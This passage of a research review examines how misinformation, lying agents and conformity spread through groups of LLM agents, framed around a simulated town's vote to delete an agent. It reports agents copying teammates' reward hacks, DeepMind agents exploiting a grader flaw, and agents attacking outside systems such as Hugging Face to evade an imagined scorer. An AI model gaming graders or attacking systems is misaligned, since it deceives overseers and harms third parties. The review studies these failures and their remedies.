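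Groups of 16 GPT-4o agents had the highest average share of right answers. Smaller groups often agreed on the wrong country, while larger ones tended to split into camps. With four agents, 26–34% of games ended in wrong agreement, depending on how strictly one defines agreement. With 128 agents, no games ended in wrong agreement, but well over half ended in a split.

The town's ten agents fall between two of the group sizes tested, eight and 16. In groups of eight, at least three-quarters of the agents reached a wrong agreement in 24% of games, and all eight did in 5%. In groups of 16, the figures were 11% and zero. The three-quarters threshold is closer to the town's 70% rule. These rates are rough because each group size had only about 40 games.

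Pavlova and Tanaka explain the errors of small groups by who happens to hold decisive evidence. In their model, an agent whose fragment settles the question keeps its answer, while an agent with an ambiguous fragment copies others. If each agent has a probability *a* of getting a fragment that points to the true country, a group of *N* agents contains no such agent with probability

(1 − *a*)ᴺ.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the probability *a* that an agent is well informed is about 0.29, so a group of four lacks a well-informed agent 25% of the time and a group of ten only 3% of the time. Without one, the group settles on whichever guess happens to spread, or follows an agent whose fragment of information is misleading. A town of ten is probably less safe than this suggests, because only the residents who were in a house can witness a theft there, and the others add no evidence.

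More trust in peers often improved the results. When all agents could see one another's current guesses, the average share of right answers rose from 54% under the instructions most skeptical of those guesses to 81% under the most trusting. When agents talked in pairs, moderate deference worked best, and too much made the group do worse. Trusting others makes sense when each agent has seen a different piece of the flag, but it would be a mistake in a town where six agents are repeating what one neighbor said.

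One well-placed agent could also correct a small group. In a game with eight agents, Pavlova and Tanaka gave one agent a more informative fragment, and the final share of right answers rose from 25% to 100%. When they replayed the game and gave that fragment to an agent whose messages took longer to reach the others, the share rose by only 13 percentage points. Each result comes from a single game, but they suggest that a witness who clears the target needs to speak early.

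### False testimony in a group that votes

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied lying and voting, neither of which is part of the Flag Game. They gave five agents partial views of a story in which characters move an object, such as a turnip that ends up in a green pantry. No agent saw every move, but their combined evidence identified the final location. The agents exchanged testimony and discussed it for three rounds. They voted privately before the testimony, after it and after each round, and could answer "unknown".

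The researchers ran each of 120 stories twice per model, once with five honest agents and once with four honest agents and a liar who had seen the last move. They then looked at the votes of the other four, counting at least three of them (75%) as a majority, which is close to the town's threshold.

A majority found the true location in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, but in only 14.2% when one agent lied. This drop overstates the danger for a removal vote, because in about half of the failures no location won a majority, and in the town the lack of a majority would save the target. The honest agents formed a majority for the liar's location in roughly 43% of runs with a liar, which is the more relevant figure.

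The models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, and the first two also ran in Emergence World's second season. A lie raised the share of votes for the false location by 38 to 44 percentage points, with no detectable difference between the models. But the researchers set the models' reasoning effort to low or none, and agents that reasoned more might have done better.

The three remaining agents mostly sided with the liar, even though another agent had also seen the last move and reported it truthfully. The three mentioned both testimonies about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's location and only 25.4% endorsed the true one.

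The design of the lies may explain part of this. The most damaging lies added a false move after the object's real last move. An agent that saw the turnip go into the pantry can't easily rule out that somebody later took it out, so the lie can be consistent with true testimony. Accusations can work the same way, since a neighbor who saw the target at the library at noon can't refute a claim that the target stole something at one o'clock.

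The gap between the honest and deceptive runs had already reached about 85% of its final size before discussion began, when the agents had only read the testimony. Discussion then pushed each group further in the direction it had started, raising the rate of correct majorities by 11 percentage points in honest groups and the rate of false majorities by 16 points in groups with a liar.

A lie could also mislead the group after the liar had left. In an additional test with GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues removed the key witness before the discussion. The other four agents found the truth in 93 of 120 runs when the witness left without saying anything useful, but in only 37 when it left after lying. So the September claim could have kept spreading through honest agents even if its author had stopped mentioning it.

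Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no evidence of their own. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they formed a false majority in 18 of 120 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. When they joined the discussion, false majorities in the whole group fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer. The observers had made everyone less certain, which is a drawback when the group needs to reach an answer but helps when a false majority could delete an innocent agent.

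### When discussion and checking help

Whether discussion corrects an error depends partly on how many agents start out wrong. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three honest agents, some of which had read a false passage. Each group debated questions about facts, common sense and morals. To measure what discussion added, the researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number misinformed.

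With one misinformed agent, debate was no better than the plain vote. On the moral questions it was 7–12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, who could have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate followed by a vote improved accuracy by up to 24 points, except with Llama-3.3 on the common-sense questions, where debate lowered accuracy.

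The gain is encouraging, but models can often work out the answers to these questions or remember them from training. They can't use general knowledge to determine whether Flora stole a credit last Tuesday, so agents in a town debate who have all heard the same rumor have less information to correct it with.

A misinformed agent had influence because it disagreed more often. When it did disagree, another agent was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. The order of speaking also mattered. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. In the town, an accuser who speaks just before the vote might have the same advantage.

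Becker and colleagues then tried two simple remedies. The first was a sentence in the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents were misinformed, this raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it did no measurable harm when the information was true. The second was an additional agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. This changed some answers but never improved accuracy. The researchers note that the added agent spoke after the others had stated their solutions, so an earlier check might work better.

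Unsupported claims can survive a later review. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a setup in which true evidence led agents to a conclusion it didn't support. A separate decision-maker then compared the agents' interpretations with the original evidence and still accepted 58–70% of the unsupported claims. The agents' agreement may have made the claims look already checked.

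Groups can also fail because the agent with the decisive fact doesn't argue for it strongly enough. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favored the right one. After discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In a removal vote, an agent that could clear the target might also stay quiet, or mention its evidence once and then give in.

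### Giving in to a unanimous majority

In the planted-testimony experiment, agents could not answer without the others' reports. Conformity experiments test whether an agent abandons an answer it could reach alone, which is harder to excuse. They are modeled on the psychologist Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer.

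*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models by showing them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first.

Those rates are low, but under the town's rule a little conformity can decide a vote. Suppose six of ten agents, including the proposer, already want a removal and need one more vote. Excluding the target, three agents remain unconvinced. If each independently gives in with a probability of 13.3%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.867³, or 35%. At the lower rate for agents that reason first, the chance is 19%.

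Soffer and colleagues also varied which group the peers belonged to. Conformity rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the model in the same group as the majority, and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in different groups. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" had an effect. One correct ally made little difference if it belonged to the majority's group, whereas in Asch's work a single ally had cut human conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A lone defender in the town may therefore do less to help other doubters resist the majority than one would on a human jury. Most of the group effects disappeared when the models reasoned first.

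Conformity also depends on what the majority says. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six frontier models tested moved toward a made-up consensus, but they almost never adopted a word far in meaning from their own choice. If this carries over to accusations, a rumor about a neighbor agents already distrust should spread more easily than one about a neighbor they like.

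None of this shows that the models changed their minds. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for evidence inside four open-weight models, using questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" An agent first answered alone (Madrid), then heard three peers insist on Rome, then answered again. When it switched to Rome, the researchers examined its internal activity for traces of the middle step, Spain, which nobody had mentioned.

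Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the researchers could still detect the original middle step in agents that had switched, clearly more often than an unrelated comparison. When they hid the agent's first answer from it, this was true of all four. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all seven agents that voted yes were convinced.

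Qwen3.5-4B also gave in more often when its first answer was hidden from it, on 89% of questions compared with 8% when the answer was visible. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests a simple safeguard, which is to have each voter write down its own view of the evidence before hearing the others and to keep that note in its prompt.

### Determined minorities

A removal can also start with a few agents that never change their position. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), pairs of agents earned points by choosing the same letter as a name. Once a whole group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used another. The share of these agents needed to switch the group to their letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

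That range is too wide to give a useful rule for the town, and the models are now old. A newer study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), doesn't narrow it much. In one run, six committed agents converted a group of 24. The study could estimate tipping points for seven of 12 models, and none fell within the human range of 21–25%.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, moved from arbitrary letters to opinions on public issues. They repeatedly showed one agent what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. If *m* runs from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone supports the first), the probability that the agent picks the first is approximately

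*P*(*m*) = ½ × {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here *β* measures how strongly the model follows a majority, and *h* measures how much it leans toward the first opinion regardless of the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With invented values of *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 80% of the group supports the second opinion, that falls to 17%, even though *h* is unchanged.

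A group of agents can stay on the side its members would normally reject if they conform strongly and lean only weakly toward the other side. De Marzo and colleagues found this combination for more than 60% of the opinion pairs they tested with Gemma 3 27B. In one run, 35 stubborn agents shifted a population of 50, which kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. Even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change on renewable energy, where the model had a firm preference.

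Names and opinions can't be false in the way an accusation like the claim in the September report can. These experiments are therefore more relevant to agents' opinions on whether a neighbor deserves deletion than to their beliefs about whether it did what others say. A shift of opinion in the town would only have to last until the seventh yes vote.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

The largest experimental study of copying, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examines conduct rather than false belief. It looks at reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study comprises 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

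Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Honest agents could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which were usually labeled accepted or rejected.

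Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, however, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated even with no accepted cheat in view, and seeing one raised this to 96%. A single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

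Vaid tested several ways of limiting the spread:

| What agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabeled cheat, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, plus the same warning | 82% |

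These figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows don't mean much. But the two rows with warnings come from the same experiment and differ only in the labeling, and the contrast between them is large. A warning worked well before the system had accepted the cheat and poorly afterward. When the cheat was unlabeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The warning had to be in the team chat; a note that an honest agent left beside its own code had almost no effect.

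Other agents still learn a method from a rejected cheat, because it shows them working code that passes the test. A removal vote might not have this problem, since an agent doesn't need a method to vote yes. But a rejected accusation can also stay in circulation, and an agent might remember it and forget that the town dismissed it.

In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, however, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that agents running on Claude are immune to their neighbors' influence. Neither result covers Opus 4.8, the model used in the second season.

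To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One agent always cheated, and none of the work was labeled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating persisted much more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

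An agent can copy a cheat while knowing that the rules forbid it, so these figures don't measure how often agents believe false claims. Vaid comes closest to measuring belief in a test of the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. After the model saw an accepted cheat, its activity was about halfway between its activity when working alone and when told that cheating was allowed. Similarly, an agent in the September vote might have taken its neighbors' yes votes as a sign that deletion was acceptable, whether or not it believed the accusation.

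### Two cases from working agents

Cheating has also spread among agents without researchers planting it. In issue 472 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a Google DeepMind project in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that displayed every accepted solution. They were told to produce genuine proofs and warned that the organizers would detect cheating.

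After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Other agents found that agent's accepted work in the library, and within 27 minutes the system had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

Only 14 of the 100 agents used the flaw, nine readily and five after some hesitation. Another 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed it. A small minority could spoil the result because a single accepted submission closed a problem for everyone. A minority has much less power under the town's voting rule, since 14% of the agents could never pass a vote to remove an agent.

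Some of the agents that gave in decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff because the grader kept accepting false proofs. Others saw rivals beat honest work with a fraction of the effort. Clark relays both explanations from DeepMind's researchers. They rest on one afternoon's run, so the percentages don't establish a general tendency.

The protesters wrote to their peers, posted on the public board and filed bug reports, and one declared a boycott. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the reports and agents had no way to dispute or remove a false solution. Vaid's results suggest that the warnings may also have failed because they went out after the system had accepted the cheats. An agent in the town has a stronger tool, because it can vote against a removal before it passes.

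A false belief played a more direct role in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Pavlova and Tanaka's summary of an independent investigation, a few agents had read a research paper about the test they were taking and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. No such check existed. The belief spread over a message board, and the agents attacked partly to evade the imagined scorer. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did.

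This is the closest documented parallel to the press account of the vote. Agents accepted an inference that none of them could verify, passed it on and acted on it together, harmfully. The inference began as an honest misreading, so a false claim can do this kind of damage even when nobody lies or plants a story. But the agents already wanted to pass their test, and the false belief mainly affected how they tried to do it. We can't tell from the investigation what they would have done without that belief.

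### How closely each design matches a removal vote

| Evidence | What it shares with the September vote | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlova and Tanaka | Agents depend on what others tell them | Nobody lies, and a wrong answer harms no one |
| Yan and colleagues | Honest agents vote after hearing false testimony | They choose a location and have no stake in the result |
| Becker and colleagues | Agents sincerely pass on misinformation | Models can often work out the answer themselves |
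| Soffer and colleagues | An agent faces a majority that is wrong | The peers are scripted and the agent has the question in front of it |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Agents follow opinion in the group | The opinions aren't claims that a record could refute |
| Vaid | Acceptance by the group makes an act seem permitted | Agents copy conduct and need not believe anything false |
| DeepMind's mathematics agents | Objections fail in a long, unscripted run | A few agents can act without winning a vote |

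The planted-testimony experiment by Yan and colleagues deserves the most weight, because it combines a false claim, honest listeners and a private vote, and uses two of the second season's models. It makes the press account easy to believe. But it can't be used to estimate a rate for removal votes, since agents may demand more evidence before deleting a neighbor than before placing a turnip in a pantry, or less if they dislike the neighbor or want its credits.

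Elimination games are a closer match on that point. In *SocialGym* (2026), language models played Survivor and Dead Last, in which players vote one another out. After a player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to the named player, compared with 24% by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive: after its first call against a player, 74% of the others' votes went to that player, who was eliminated 69% of the time.

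If the eight undecided agents in a town of ten each independently had a 65% chance of following an accuser, a removal would pass about 43% of the time. That estimate is probably too high for the town, because its agents can vote no and leave everyone alive. In an elimination game, the aim is to vote someone out, and a player that ignores a call to vote against one player usually has to vote against another.
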